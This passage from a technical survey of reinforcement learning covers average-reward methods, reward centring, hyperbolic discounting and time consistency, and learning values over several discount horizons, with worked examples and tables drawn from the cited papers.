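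Averaging the rates can give the wrong reward per hour. A courier who alternates between the jobs earns 11 in five hours, or 2.2 per hour, but the plain average of the two rates is 2.25. Shtossel and colleagues propose a modified harmonic mean, mainly for rewards and durations whose distributions change over time. For these two jobs it gives 2.22, which is still higher than 2.2. They prove that, for positive rewards, the harmonic mean equals total reward divided by total time only when an action's reward is uncorrelated with the time it takes per unit of reward. When the two differ, an agent meant to maximise reward per hour should use the ratio of totals. It can use recent totals if conditions are changing.

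### Decisions that cannot be undone

Even the assumption that an environment is weakly communicating excludes mistakes that permanently affect the achievable average reward. A robot that drives down a slope it can't climb, or breaks a part it can't replace, permanently changes the best average reward it can achieve. In such multichain environments, a single number R̄ is not enough because the best average reward depends on the state.

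Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, split the problem into parts. Their algorithm needs to know which states each action can lead to, but not the probabilities or rewards. It has four stages:

1. It divides the states into groups in which the agent can move around freely and remain for as long as it likes, plus states that the agent only passes through.
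2. It runs RVI Q-learning inside each group to find the best average reward there.
3. It treats each group as a single state with a choice between staying forever, which is worth the group's average reward, and leaving through one of the exits. Ordinary undiscounted Q-learning solves this smaller problem.
4. It combines the choices into one policy.

For example, suppose a robot on a plateau can earn a reward of 0.5 per step forever. If it drives down the slope, it has a 0.7 probability of reaching a valley where it earns 0.8 per step, and otherwise it ends up in a ditch where it earns nothing. Leaving gives an expected average reward of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 per step, so the robot should leave. If the probability of reaching the valley were 0.6, the expected average would be 0.48 and the robot should stay.

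Yu and Heidt prove that the algorithm finds a policy with the best average reward from every state after a finite time. But the policy may collect poor rewards on its way to the right group, since these do not affect the average. Two further versions improve on this. All three may need data from several starting points or a simulator, because a robot in the ditch can't learn more about the plateau.

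### How much data learning takes

Convergence theorems often don't bound how long learning takes. *Sample Complexity of Average-Reward Q-Learning* (Jiao, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gives a bound for weakly communicating environments, using an algorithm with a discount factor. The algorithm is ordinary Q-learning with γ raised in stages, for example ½, ⅔, ¾ and so on, which lengthens the effective horizon by one step at each stage. It multiplies rewards by 1−γ so that the values approach the average reward instead of growing without limit.

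Let S and A be the numbers of states and actions, H the gap between the largest and smallest differential values under the best policy, and ε the acceptable error. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, Jiao and colleagues' algorithm needs SAH³/ε³ samples to estimate the best average reward and SAH⁵/ε⁵ to find a policy within ε of it. In the worst case, no algorithm can find such a policy with fewer than about SAH/ε² samples. Halving ε multiplies the number of samples this algorithm needs to find a policy by 32, while the lower bound increases by a factor of 4.

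For the bus engine, rescaling the rewards to between 0 and 1 gives H = ⅔. With ε = 0.01, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the formulas give about 1.2 million samples for the average reward, 5.3 billion for the policy and 27,000 for the lower bound. These are worst-case figures, and a real learner would solve such a small problem with far fewer samples. They also assume a simulator that can sample every action in every state in each round.

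More complicated algorithms come closer to the limit. Jiao and colleagues cite a 2025 method by Lee, Bravo and Cominetti that needs about SAH²/ε² samples. It reduces the noise in each update by reusing earlier estimates.

### Subtracting the average from discounted rewards

An agent can also use an estimate of the average reward while still discounting. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) subtracts the estimate from every reward and then runs a discounted algorithm as usual.

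This helps because a discounted value is the sum of a constant that depends on the average reward, the differential value and an error that vanishes as γ approaches 1:

V(s) = r̄/(1−γ) + h(s) + e(s)

Each reward can be split into the average reward r̄ and its difference from r̄. With discounting, the constant r̄ received at every step adds up to r̄/(1−γ). The discounted differences add up to h(s) + e(s), called the centred value.

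Naik and colleagues illustrate this with three states in a loop, A, B and C, with a reward of 3 for moving from A to B and nothing otherwise, so the average reward is 1 per step.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discounted value, γ = 0.8 | 6.15 | 3.93 | 4.92 |
| Discounted value, γ = 0.99 | 101.01 | 98.99 | 99.99 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.8 | 1.15 | −1.07 | −0.08 |
| Centred value, γ = 0.99 | 1.01 | −1.01 | −0.01 |
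| Differential value | 1 | −1 | 0 |

At γ = 0.99, the discounted values are all around 100, but only the gaps of 1 or 2 between them matter for choosing actions. A neural network that is off by 1% can therefore put two states in the wrong order, whereas a 1% error in centred values is too small to do so.

The constant also takes a long time to learn. If every value is too low by the same amount b, the agent's target for each state is too low by γb. The target and the current value therefore differ by only (1−γ)b, and each update of a state removes a fraction α(1−γ) of the shortfall. With α = 0.1, halving the shortfall takes about 69 updates per state at γ = 0.9, 693 at 0.99 and 6,931 at 0.999.

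A shortfall that is the same in every entry would not change any decision. But the agent updates some actions much more often than others, so during training some entries include nearly all of the constant and others almost none of it. If the table starts at zero, positive rewards make rarely tried actions look worse than they are, while negative rewards make them look better, which encourages exploration. Nguyen and colleagues used this effect deliberately when they subtracted a constant from the rewards of their genetic-algorithm agent.

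The simplest way to estimate r̄ is a running average of the rewards received. This fails if the agent learns about one policy while following another. Naik and colleagues tested the running average on seven states in a row, where the policy being learned about moved left or right with equal probability and earned 0.25 per step. When the agent instead moved right more often, the running average settled near 0.5. An error of 0.25 in the average shifts every value by 0.25/(1−γ), or 25 at γ = 0.99. Updating the estimate with δ, as in Differential Q-learning, brought it much closer to 0.25.

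### How much centring helps

The main test was a queue in which jobs of four priorities, worth 1, 2, 4 or 8, need a server. The agent accepts or rejects each job, and an accepted job occupies a server for a random time. Naik and colleagues ran tabular Q-learning 50 times at each setting and tuned the learning rate separately for the centred and ordinary versions. The table shows the typical size of the learned values at the end of training.

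| γ | With centring | Ordinary Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 4.8 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 13 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 27 |
| 0.99 | 0.4 | 268 |
| 0.999 | 0.5 | 1,434 |

Ordinary Q-learning seems not to have finished learning the constant at γ = 0.999. The values at 0.9 and 0.99 both imply an average reward of about 2.7 per step, so the values at 0.999 should be near 2,700, but the agent had reached only about half of that.

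Centring matched or improved the reward per step at every discount factor. Ordinary Q-learning did worse when γ was close to 1, whereas the centred version kept improving as γ rose to 1 over a wide range of settings. Naik and colleagues report these gains as learning curves, not as single numbers. Adding a constant between −8 and 8 to all the rewards substantially changed how ordinary Q-learning behaved but made little difference to the centred version.

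The results on other tasks were similar but less uniform. When the agent had to move a puck to changing targets or hold a pendulum upright, ordinary Q-learning improved as γ rose to an intermediate value and then got worse, so tuning γ would recover part of the benefit of centring. In a game of catching falling fruit, ordinary Q-learning did well even at high discount factors until the rewards were shifted.

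Centring could also make it easier to change γ during training. An agent with r̄ and the centred values can immediately estimate its discounted values at a new γ, because most of the change is in the term r̄/(1−γ). Naik and colleagues suggested this but did not test it.

The method does not work for episodic tasks. If an agent receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches a goal, the average reward is −1, and subtracting it makes every reward zero. All policies then look equally good, including those that never reach the goal.

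### Average reward with neural networks

With a neural network, even estimating the average reward becomes harder. In a table, an error of δ changes the action's value by exactly αδ. This fixed relationship kept R̄ in step with the table in the two-state example. In a network, an update changes shared parameters, so the action's value may change by much more or less than αδ.

Rojas and Lee (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and The Tale of Two Temporal Difference Errors*, calculate the mismatch for a value that is a weighted sum of features. After an update on one transition, the value changes by αδ times the sum of the squared features. If 32 features equal 1 and the rest equal 0, it changes by 32 times as much as the error implies. The relation is less predictable with neural networks and batch updates. If R̄ is updated using δ while the values change by a different amount, the discrepancy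 enters the next error and can build up.

Rojas and Lee's remedy is to measure how far the network's predictions actually moved, divide by α, and update R̄ with the result. On the video game Breakout, R̄ could diverge when a deep version of Differential Q-learning used the usual error, and the new update made it much more stable. The algorithm also learned faster early on with the new update than with an older fix that used the smallest error in each batch. Rojas and Lee tuned both methods over 20 combinations of learning rates and plotted eight runs of each.

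These experiments help a designer who has already chosen average reward, but they don't compare it with discounting. The Breakout test had no discounted agent. In a second test, on Pong, both agents used reward centring with γ fixed at 0.99.

Yiming Zhang and Keith Ross (2021) compared the two objectives on simulated robots. They adapted TRPO, a policy-gradient algorithm that limits how far the policy can change in each update, to maximise average reward. TRPO's limit comes from a bound on the error in the estimated improvement, but for discounted returns this bound grows to infinity as γ approaches 1. Zhang and Ross derived a bound for average reward that depends on how quickly the agent moves between states under a policy. They compared their version with ordinary TRPO at several discount factors, which is a stronger test than using a single default γ, and reported that theirs did significantly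 better on the hardest tasks.

Yukinari Hisaki and Isao Ono (2024) built RVI-SAC by combining RVI Q-learning with soft actor-critic (SAC). They compared it with SAC at several discount factors and described its performance as competitive. Jacob Adamczyk and colleagues (2025) developed another average-reward version of SAC, which estimates R̄ from sampled rewards. They reported better results than earlier average-reward algorithms, but comparing average-reward algorithms with each other can't show whether removing the discount helped.

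Benchmarks with simulated robots usually end the episode when the robot falls, but average-reward algorithms need a task that continues. A common solution is to stand the robot up again and subtract a penalty, called the reset cost, from its reward. If the penalty is too small, the robot may run recklessly and fall often, and if it is too large, the robot may hardly move. A designer who uses a fixed penalty therefore no longer has to choose γ, but has to choose the size of the penalty. RVI-SAC adjusts it automatically.

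### A scaled constant can do the same job

John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy questioned the advantage of average-reward learning in *On Average Versus Discounted Reward Temporal-Difference Learning* (2002). They studied agents that estimate the values of a fixed policy as weighted sums of features, usually including a constant feature that lets the agent raise or lower all values together. They showed that as γ approaches 1, discounted learning ends up with the same differences in value between states as average-reward learning. They also argued that both learn at a similar speed if the constant feature is scaled suitably. The advantages that earlier experimenters had found might therefore have come from poor scaling.

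A short calculation shows how this applies to reward centring. Let the constant feature equal c, and let b be its contribution to every value, so that V(s) = b + v(s). The discounted error is

δ = r + γ[b + v(s′)] − [b + v(s)] = r − (1−γ)b + γv(s′) − v(s).

Here (1−γ)b is subtracted from the reward, just as R̄ is in centring. After each step, the usual update adds αc²δ to b, so it adds (1−γ)c²αδ to (1−γ)b. This is the centring update for R̄ with η = (1−γ)c².

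With c = 1 and γ = 0.99, η is only 0.01, so the agent learns the average reward slowly. Raising c to 10 makes η equal to 1, but at γ = 0.999, c has to be about 32 to give the same η. A designer who raises γ without also raising c therefore makes the agent learn the average reward more slowly.

When values are weighted sums of features and R̄ is updated using δ, centring is identical to adding a constant feature of the right scale. The equivalence is not exact for neural networks, in which the other features change during training. Naik and colleagues say that a constant feature can't match centring because its weight interacts with all the others as the agent learns, which fairly describes a constant of ordinary size. Ordinary Q-learning in the queue experiment had no constant feature, so the results do not show that centring would beat a well-scaled one. The practical advantage of centring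 is that a single η can work at every γ, including γ = 1, where no finite c is large enough.

### Why discounting remains the default

Average-reward learning can be unstable when the learning rate is too high, and discounted learning is known to have the same weakness. Kim, Cho and Laber (2025), in *Implicit Updates for Average-Reward Temporal Difference Learning*, evaluated a policy in an environment with 100 states. Learning was slow at learning rates below 0.2, but modestly higher rates made the error grow rapidly. They reduced this instability by automatically shrinking the update when the features are large, a method researchers had already used with discounting.

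Designers have other, stronger reasons to use discounting. Tabular Q-learning with discounting converges in any finite environment, even one with irreversible decisions, so the designer doesn't need to know how the states are connected. Many common tasks, from board games to language model training, are also episodic, and average reward doesn't fit them without changes such as a reset penalty.

Removing γ also removes a useful way to reduce noise. In tests by Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, PPO always did best with a discount factor below 1, even when scored by undiscounted return. An average-reward algorithm has no discount factor to lower, although it can still use λ to limit how far ahead sampled rewards count.

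A designer who wants a high average reward can often get most of it by raising γ, since in any environment with finitely many states and actions, a policy that is optimal for a high enough γ also maximises average reward. Centring makes high values of γ easier to use and takes only a small change to an existing program. The case for dropping γ is strongest for tasks that never end and have consequences so delayed that no practical discount factor would give them enough weight.

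## Hyperbolic discounting in deep reinforcement learning

Average-reward methods remove the discount. Hyperbolic discounting keeps it but changes its shape, giving a reward at delay t the weight

1/(1 + kt),

where a larger k means a steeper fall. Fedus, Gelada and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons*, built a deep reinforcement learning agent around this function. They cite many experiments in which people, monkeys, rats and pigeons seem to discount this way, though researchers have debated how accurate the model is.

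With k = 1, the first step of delay halves a reward's weight, while the tenth only lowers it from 1/10 to 1/11. An agent's choice between two rewards can therefore change when both are delayed equally. Suppose it can have a reward of 1 now or 1.1 one step later. These are worth 1 and 0.55, so it takes the 1. If both rewards are delayed by t more steps, they are worth 1/(1+t) and 1.1/(2+t). These values are equal at t = 9, and beyond that the larger reward is worth more (0.050 against 0.048 at t = 20). An exponential discounter compares 1 with 1.1γ however far away the rewards are, so its choice never changes.

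### Discounting for an unknown hazard

If a process has a known, constant chance of ending at each step (its hazard rate), the right weights for future rewards are exponential. Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that hyperbolic weights can follow when the hazard rate is constant but unknown.

Let λ be the hazard rate, so that the chance of surviving t steps is e^(−λt) and γ = e^(−λ). Suppose the agent's belief about λ is an exponential distribution with mean k, whose density is (1/k)e^(−λ/k). Low hazards are then the most likely, but high ones are possible. The overall chance of surviving t steps is the average over all possible hazards:

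∫ (1/k)e^(−λ/k) × e^(−λt) dλ = (1/k) × 1/(1/k + t) = 1/(1 + kt).

The integral runs from 0 to infinity, and the middle step uses the fact that e^(−aλ) integrates to 1/a, where a = 1/k + t.

A simpler case shows why the curve flattens. Suppose half of all environments are dangerous, with a 50% chance of surviving each step, and half are safe, with a 99% chance. An agent that can't tell which it is in has a 74.5% chance of surviving the first step. If it survives ten steps, it is almost certainly in a safe environment, and its chance of surviving the next step is 98.9%. An extra step of delay therefore reduces the value of a distant reward by a much smaller proportion than that of an immediate one.

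Other beliefs about the hazard give other discount curves. If λ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and k, the weight at delay t is (1 − e^(−kt))/(kt). Schultheis, Rothkopf and Koeppl (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting*, use a gamma distribution, which includes Sozou's exponential distribution as a special case. The weight at delay t is then 1/(1 + t/β)^α, and the expected hazard after t steps of survival is α/(β + t). With Sozou's distribution and k = 0.05, the expected hazard falls from 0.05 at the start to 0.025 after 20 steps.

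### Building hyperbolic values from exponential ones

Bootstrapping relies on a constant γ. Hyperbolic weights do not shrink by a constant factor, so this shortcut fails.

Fedus and colleagues get around the problem in three stages:

1. They write the hyperbolic function as a mixture of exponential ones: 1/(1 + kt) = ∫ w(γ)γᵗ dγ, with γ running from 0 to 1 and w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1).
2. They train a neural network with several outputs on shared lower layers. Each output learns action values for its own γ by ordinary bootstrapping.
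3. They multiply each output by w(γ) and by the gap to the next γ, then add the results. The agent takes the action with the highest total.

The mixture is easiest to check at k = 1, where w(γ) = 1 and the integral of γᵗ over γ from 0 to 1 is 1/(t+1). A value is a sum of discounted rewards, so mixing the values for each γ gives the same result as mixing the discounts.

A computer can use only a few discount factors, so it matters which ones the designer picks. If k = 1 and the designer picks ten evenly spaced values from 0 to 0.9, the approximate weight is 0.45 at a delay of one step, close to the correct 0.5. At ten steps it is 0.049 instead of 0.091, and at 50 steps it is 0.0005 instead of 0.020. Rewards that far away get nearly all their weight from discount factors close to 1, so Fedus and colleagues space their values more closely there. They also cap the values below 1 because learning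 can become unstable as γ approaches 1. With this cap, the approximation still falls exponentially at very long delays.

The mixture is exact only when every output estimates the value of the same policy. In ordinary Q-learning, each output would bootstrap from the action with the highest estimated value at its own γ. The outputs could then describe different policies, and their weighted sum would not be the hyperbolic value of any of those policies.

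### Pathworld

That catch does not arise in Pathworld, the task Fedus and colleagues designed to test the method, because the agent makes only one decision. It chooses a path and follows it to the end. Path i is i² steps long and has a reward of i at the end. There is no hazard during training. At test time, each episode has a hidden hazard rate drawn from Sozou's exponential distribution with k = 0.05, and the agent gets the reward only if it survives the whole path.

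The expected reward on path i is therefore i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares it with the values that each of two fixed discount factors gives for the same lengths and rewards.

| Path | Steps | Expected reward | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.92 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 3.41 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 3.89 |
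| 7 | 49 | 2.03 | 2.02 | 4.28 |
| 10 | 100 | 1.67 | 0.80 | 3.66 |

Paths 4 and 5 are equally good. An agent with γ = 0.99 takes path 7 and loses about 9% of the achievable reward. An agent with γ = 0.975 takes path 4, so tuning γ is enough to get the decision right.

The hyperbolic agent values all the paths correctly, with a mean squared error of 0.002, while the errors for five single discount factors ranged from 0.566 to 2.809. This accuracy matters if the available paths change. If only paths 1 and 10 were open, the agent with γ = 0.975 would take path 1, although path 10 is worth 75% more.

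Fedus and colleagues also tested agents that assumed the wrong hazard. With the true k still at 0.05, the error was 0.493 for an agent that assumed 0.1, 0.814 for 0.025 and 1.281 for 0.2. They conclude that a hyperbolic agent with the wrong k is generally more reliable than an exponential one. This holds against most of the discount factors they tried, but the best single γ had an error of 0.566, lower than two of the three hyperbolic agents with the wrong k.

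Another test used hazards drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean. The error with hyperbolic discounting was 0.235, slightly below the 0.266 for γ = 0.975. The errors for γ = 0.95 and γ = 0.99 were 0.470 and 4.029. So a hyperbolic agent is less likely to be badly wrong than one with an untuned γ, but it can be only slightly more accurate than one with a well-tuned γ when it assumes the wrong hazard distribution.

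### When hyperbolic discounting should help

Fedus and colleagues expect hyperbolic discounting to help only if the hazard is uncertain, for instance because each episode has a new hidden rate, and the agent must choose between smaller, sooner rewards and larger, later ones. If the hazard λ is the same in every episode, a single γ = e^(−λ) is correct, and a designer can find it by tuning. If the path with the best short-term reward is also best in the long term, every discount function leads to the same policy.

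Like the argument for a known hazard, this one assumes that the agent's actions do not change the risk. Fedus and colleagues acknowledge this limit.

Few standard benchmarks meet these conditions. Fedus and colleagues found that their agent's gains on Atari games came mostly from learning values for several horizons at once, since acting on hyperbolic values made no significant difference.

### Why plans can fall apart

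The main difficulty with hyperbolic discounting, as the economist Robert Strotz pointed out in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955), is that a plan judged best now may no longer be judged best when its later steps arrive. A decision-maker who reapplies the same discount function at every moment, measuring delay from the present, avoids this problem and is time-consistent only if the function is exponential.

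If d(t) is the weight on a reward at delay t, then rewards at delays t and t+1 have relative weight d(t+1)/d(t) today. After t steps, the same two rewards are at delays 0 and 1, so their relative weight is d(1)/d(0). A plan made today is safe from reversal only if these ratios are equal for every t, which means that each step multiplies the weight by the same factor.

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, considered agents whose discount function can change with age. Such an agent is consistent if and only if the relative weights of future dates stay the same throughout its life. An agent can discount hyperbolically and still be consistent if it measures delays from the start of the episode instead of from the present. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes another consistent scheme in which the agent becomes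 more far-sighted as it ages.

The table shows the difference for k = 1 and a choice between a reward of 1 at step 20 and a reward of 1.1 at step 21. The "restarting clock" columns measure delay from the moment of decision. The "running clock" columns measure it from step 0, then divide the resulting weight by the weight of the current step.

| Step at which the agent decides | 1, restarting clock | 1.1, restarting clock | 1, running clock | 1.1, running clock |
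|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.048 | 0.050 | 0.048 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 0.091 | 0.092 | 0.524 | 0.550 |
| 15 | 0.167 | 0.157 | 0.762 | 0.800 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.55 | 1 | 1.05 |

With a restarting clock, the agent plans to wait for the later reward of 1.1, but after step 11 it prefers the earlier reward. If the clock keeps running instead, the agent always values the later reward 5% more.

If discounting reflects an unknown hazard, the running clock is correct. An agent's survival to step 20 suggests that its hazard is low, so its chance of surviving one more step is 21/22, or about 95%. Restarting the clock ignores this evidence and resets the chance to 50%.

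Partha Dasgupta and Eric Maskin made a related point in *Uncertainty and Hyperbolic Discounting* (2005). Sozou's model explains why people might choose differently between two near rewards and two distant ones, but not why they change their minds about the same two rewards as the date approaches, as in Strotz's example of people who save for Christmas early in the year and then spend the money on a summer holiday. Under Sozou's model, a saver whose reward has not yet disappeared should become more patient.

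### A policy that depends on elapsed time

Fedus and colleagues' agent uses a stationary policy, which chooses actions from the current state alone. Suppose an episode can start either at a fork or 20 steps before it, and the fork offers a reward of 1 at once or 1.1 one step later. With an unknown hazard and k = 1, an agent that starts at the fork should take the 1, because waiting is worth 0.55. An agent that has survived 20 steps to reach the fork should wait, because waiting is then worth 1.05. The state is the same in both cases, so a stationary policy must choose wrongly in one of them.

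Schultheis and colleagues therefore make the value and the policy depend on elapsed time. They work in continuous time, where the Bellman equation becomes

hazard(t) × V(x, t) = max over actions of [ reward rate + expected rate of change of V ].

The left side is the value the agent expects to lose to the hazard per unit of time. On the right, V can change because the state x moves or because time passes. With exponential discounting the hazard is constant, and if the task does not change over time, V depends only on x.

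The algorithm trains a neural network to predict V from the state and the time. It samples many states and times, measures how much the two sides of the equation differ, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. It needs a known model of the environment and a finite set of actions.

They tested it on two simulated problems. In one, an agent receives a steady income and can spend it for an immediate reward or invest it to earn interest. It spends at first, while the risk of termination seems high, and invests later. In the other, the agent moves along a line with a small reward nearby on the right and a large one further away on the left. Unless it starts close to the large reward, it first goes right, and after surviving for a while it turns left. In between, its best choice is to stay put for a time, because the risk is still too high for the long trip left but it would soon have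 to undo any move to the right. Exponential discounting produced no such changes over time.

Schultheis and colleagues also proved that Sozou's basic hyperbolic function can give infinite values in tasks that never end, because its weights add up to infinity. Their weights 1/(1 + t/β)^α give finite values for bounded rewards when α is above 1, but Sozou's function has α equal to 1. Fedus and colleagues avoid the problem by considering only episodes with finite values.

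### Reweighting the horizons

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026), in *Decoupling Time and Risk*, bring elapsed time into the method with several discount factors. The correct recursion for any discount function d is

Qₜ(s, a) = r(s, a) + [d(t+1)/d(t)] × expected max Qₜ₊₁(s′, ·).

For hyperbolic discounting with k = 1, the factor in brackets is ½ at the first step, then ⅔, then ¾. If the episode length is known, a program can solve the equation exactly by working backwards from the last step.

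For larger problems, Moghimi and colleagues keep one network output per discount factor but change how the agent combines them. If output i has discount factor γᵢ and initial weight wᵢ, its weight at step t becomes

wᵢγᵢᵗ / (w₁γ₁ᵗ + w₂γ₂ᵗ + …).

In the earlier example with dangerous and safe environments, the discount factors are 0.5 and 0.99, each with an initial weight of 50%. After the agent survives one step, the weight on 0.99 is 66%, and after ten steps it is 99.9%. By Bayes' rule, each weight is the probability that γᵢ is the true survival rate, given that the agent has survived for t steps.

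The network also receives the step number as an input. Every output bootstraps from the same next action, the one with the highest combined value, so all of them describe the same policy.

### Results on Atari games

Moghimi and colleagues compared their agent, whose weights change, with a version that keeps the weights fixed, as Fedus and colleagues' method does. Both used hyperbolic discounting with k = 0.05 and ten discount factors. They trained each agent three times on each of 50 games, for 40 million frames instead of the usual 200 million. The table compares their agent's results with those of the fixed-weight version and three others.

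| Compared with | Games won, out of 50 | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed weights | 39 | 18.1% |
| Fixed weights, with the step number as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Same ten outputs, acting on the largest γ only | 36 | 17.0% |
| Single γ of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

Moghimi and colleagues attribute the improvement to time consistency. The comparison in the second row supports this explanation, since both agents receive the step number and differ only in their weights. But the median lead there is less than half the lead in the first row, which suggests that much of the gain comes from receiving the step number.

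The remaining lead may come mainly from a simpler cause, which is that changing the weights makes the agent more far-sighted for most of a long game. With fixed weights and k = 0.05, a reward 20 steps away always counts half as much as an immediate one. With changing weights, the delay that halves a reward's value grows by one step for every step the agent survives, until the largest γ limits it. After 200 steps, this delay is about 220 steps.

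The agent that always acts on the largest γ is far-sighted from the start, and it lost in 36 games. However, neither it nor the agent with a γ of 0.99 received the step number. An exponential agent with a high γ and access to the step number would be a fairer test, but Moghimi and colleagues did not include one.

The games also do not test the main reason for using hyperbolic weights. They do not introduce a new hidden hazard in each episode, and the researchers measured returns from the clipped game rewards, not survival under unfamiliar risks. The results show that changing the weights improves this kind of agent on Atari, but not that hyperbolic discounting makes it more robust.

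### Imitating people or surviving hazards

Whether the restarting clock is a mistake depends on what the agent is for. A designer who wants to model Strotz's savers needs an agent that plans to wait and then gives in, as an agent with a restarting clock does. At step 0 it would even accept a small penalty to commit itself to the later reward, much as some people put their Christmas money in accounts they can't easily draw on. Moghimi and colleagues' correction removes this behaviour.

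Schultheis and colleagues say that a static policy fails to model preference reversals, but they mean reversals that happen as time passes, such as switching from spending to investing. Their simulated agents become more patient, while Strotz's savers become less patient. A model of human choice has to reproduce the kind of reversal that people show.

Moghimi and colleagues' example of human-like behaviour shows how easily the effect of a hyperbolic shape can be confused with that of a lower γ. Their simulated investor can pay for one goal halfway through a period and for another, twice as valuable, at the end. In the 30-step version, with attitudes to risk left out, the investor reached the early goal 44% of the time with hyperbolic discounting and 28% of the time with γ = 0.99. They describe this as a preference reversal that exponential discounting can't capture. But because rewards come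 at only two dates, a single γ of about 0.98 gives the two goals the same relative weight as the hyperbolic function. The 10-step version needs a γ of about 0.96, so the hyperbolic shape matters only when one agent has to handle both versions.

Changing one's mind can also be sensible. In Dasgupta and Maskin's model, a blackbird can watch either a raspberry bush or a blackberry bush that offers more food but will probably ripen later. Either may ripen early. The bird starts with the blackberries, partly because they might ripen early. If they still haven't ripened when the raspberries are nearly due, an early harvest has become less likely, and the bird does better to switch. This looks like the savers' impatience, but it comes from uncertainty about when rewards arrive. An agent that copied this behaviour by applying hyperbolic discounting afresh at each step would also switch when the arrival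 times are certain and switching leaves it worse off.

A designer who wants robustness to an unknown hazard should judge the agent by the undiscounted reward it collects before the hazard ends the episode. The discount must then count time from the start of the episode, and the weights should follow from the designer's beliefs about the hazard, which may not give a hyperbolic curve. Alternatively, the designer can leave out the discount, draw a hidden hazard rate for each training episode, and end the episode at random at that rate. Fedus and colleagues' equivalence between hazards and discounts implies that every policy has the same expected value either way, although random endings make the returns noisier. The agent still needs to know how many steps have passed, because its own survival is its only evidence about the hazard.

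## Learning values over several horizons at once

Fedus and colleagues also tested their hyperbolic agent on Atari games. They built it on Rainbow, a deep Q-network with several improvements, and called it Hyper-Rainbow. It beat Rainbow on 14 of 19 randomly chosen games, with three runs of each.

Hyper-Rainbow differs from Rainbow in two ways. It learns values for ten discount factors instead of one, and it chooses actions by their hyperbolic value. To separate the two changes, Fedus and colleagues trained Multi-Rainbow, which learns the same ten sets of values but always acts on the set with the largest γ, 0.99. It did nearly as well as Hyper-Rainbow, and the difference was not significant. Because Multi-Rainbow chooses actions with ordinary exponential discounting, its gains over Rainbow must come from learning values over several horizons.

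This is probably because the ten outputs share the network's lower layers. Those layers have to learn features that predict rewards over all ten horizons, which gives them more to learn from than a single value would. Researchers call such an extra training goal an auxiliary task.

Across the 60 games in the final results, Multi-Rainbow scored higher than Rainbow on 39, lower on 18 and the same on 3. Some differences were very large, such as 64,985 against Rainbow's 11,792 on Seaquest and 889 against Rainbow's 21,591 on Private Eye. With only three runs per game, the overall count is better evidence than the score on any single game.

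Fedus and colleagues also tried the auxiliary task on C51, a simpler agent that predicts the probabilities of different returns, and it helped on nine of ten games. The task also worked well with returns over several steps, one of Rainbow's improvements. But adding prioritised replay, which reuses experiences with larger prediction errors more often, hurt on four of the ten games. They had set the priorities by averaging the errors of all ten outputs. Using only the error at the largest γ looked better in preliminary runs.

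The ten horizons may have been fairly similar. If the smaller discount factors follow the formula that Fedus and colleagues give for the largest, the listed settings put them between about 0.969 and 0.99, which correspond to horizons of about 33 to 100 steps. These horizons are all shorter than the one the agent acts on. This may explain why Zhang, Laroche and colleagues saw the opposite effect with PPO, where an intermediate horizon lost its advantage once the network also had to predict values for much longer horizons.

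### A value as a sum of differences

Romoff, Henderson and colleagues (2019), in *Separating value functions across time-scales*, use short horizons to help learn a long one. Their method, TD(Δ), learns the value at the smallest γ and the differences between the values at successive discount factors. These add up to the value at the largest γ.

Each difference has its own Bellman equation. For discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95, let W be the value at 0.95 minus the value at 0.9. The immediate reward is the same in both and cancels, which leaves

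W(s) = expected [ 0.05 × V₀.₉(s′) + 0.95 × W(s′) ].

The short-horizon value at the next state therefore acts as the reward for learning W. If every step gives a reward of 1, the two values are 10 and 20, so W is 10, and the right-hand side is also 0.5 + 9.5 = 10.

Splitting the value helps only if the parts are treated differently. Romoff and colleagues prove that, when values are weighted sums of features, TD(Δ) produces exactly the same estimates as ordinary learning if all the parts start from matching values and share one learning rate and one product of γ and λ. Short-horizon parts can instead learn from fewer sampled rewards, which reduces noise, but any error in them carries over into the longer-horizon parts.

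Romoff and colleagues added TD(Δ) to PPO and ran it ten times on each of nine difficult Atari games. They compared it with ordinary PPO and with a version of PPO whose value network had as many outputs as TD(Δ)'s. They tested two versions of TD(Δ). The first kept the product of γ and λ equal across the parts, which requires a λ above 1 at the shortest horizons. The second capped λ at 1. The table shows seven of the games.

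| Game | Rewards per 100 steps | Better PPO baseline | TD(Δ), equal products | TD(Δ), λ capped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hero | 13.5 | 23,511 | 29,074 | 29,014 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 13.3 | 1,888 | 2,273 | 2,241 |
| Q*bert | 12.3 | 11,735 | 13,428 | 13,092 |
| Bank Heist | 6.3 | 1,199 | 1,183 | 1,166 |
| Amidar | 4.6 | 611 | 731 | 672 |
| Zaxxon | 1.2 | 7,366 | 396 | 3,291 |
| Wizard of Wor | 1.1 | 3,408 | 2,118 | 2,440 |

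TD(Δ) did best where rewards were frequent and clearly worse on Zaxxon and Wizard of Wor, where they were rare. When rewards are rare, the short-horizon values are close to zero most of the time, so they help little in learning the longer-horizon ones. Using only two parts, with a longer minimum horizon, brought the scores on these two games close to PPO's. A designer who uses TD(Δ) may therefore have to tune several discount factors instead of one.

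### One network for any γ

A network with ten outputs can estimate values for only ten discount factors. *Gamma-Nets* (Sherstan, Dohare and colleagues, 2019) gives the network γ as an input, so that it can estimate the value at any γ in its training range. This is possible because the reward and two states from a single transition can be reused to compute a prediction error for every γ, with only the multiplier changing.

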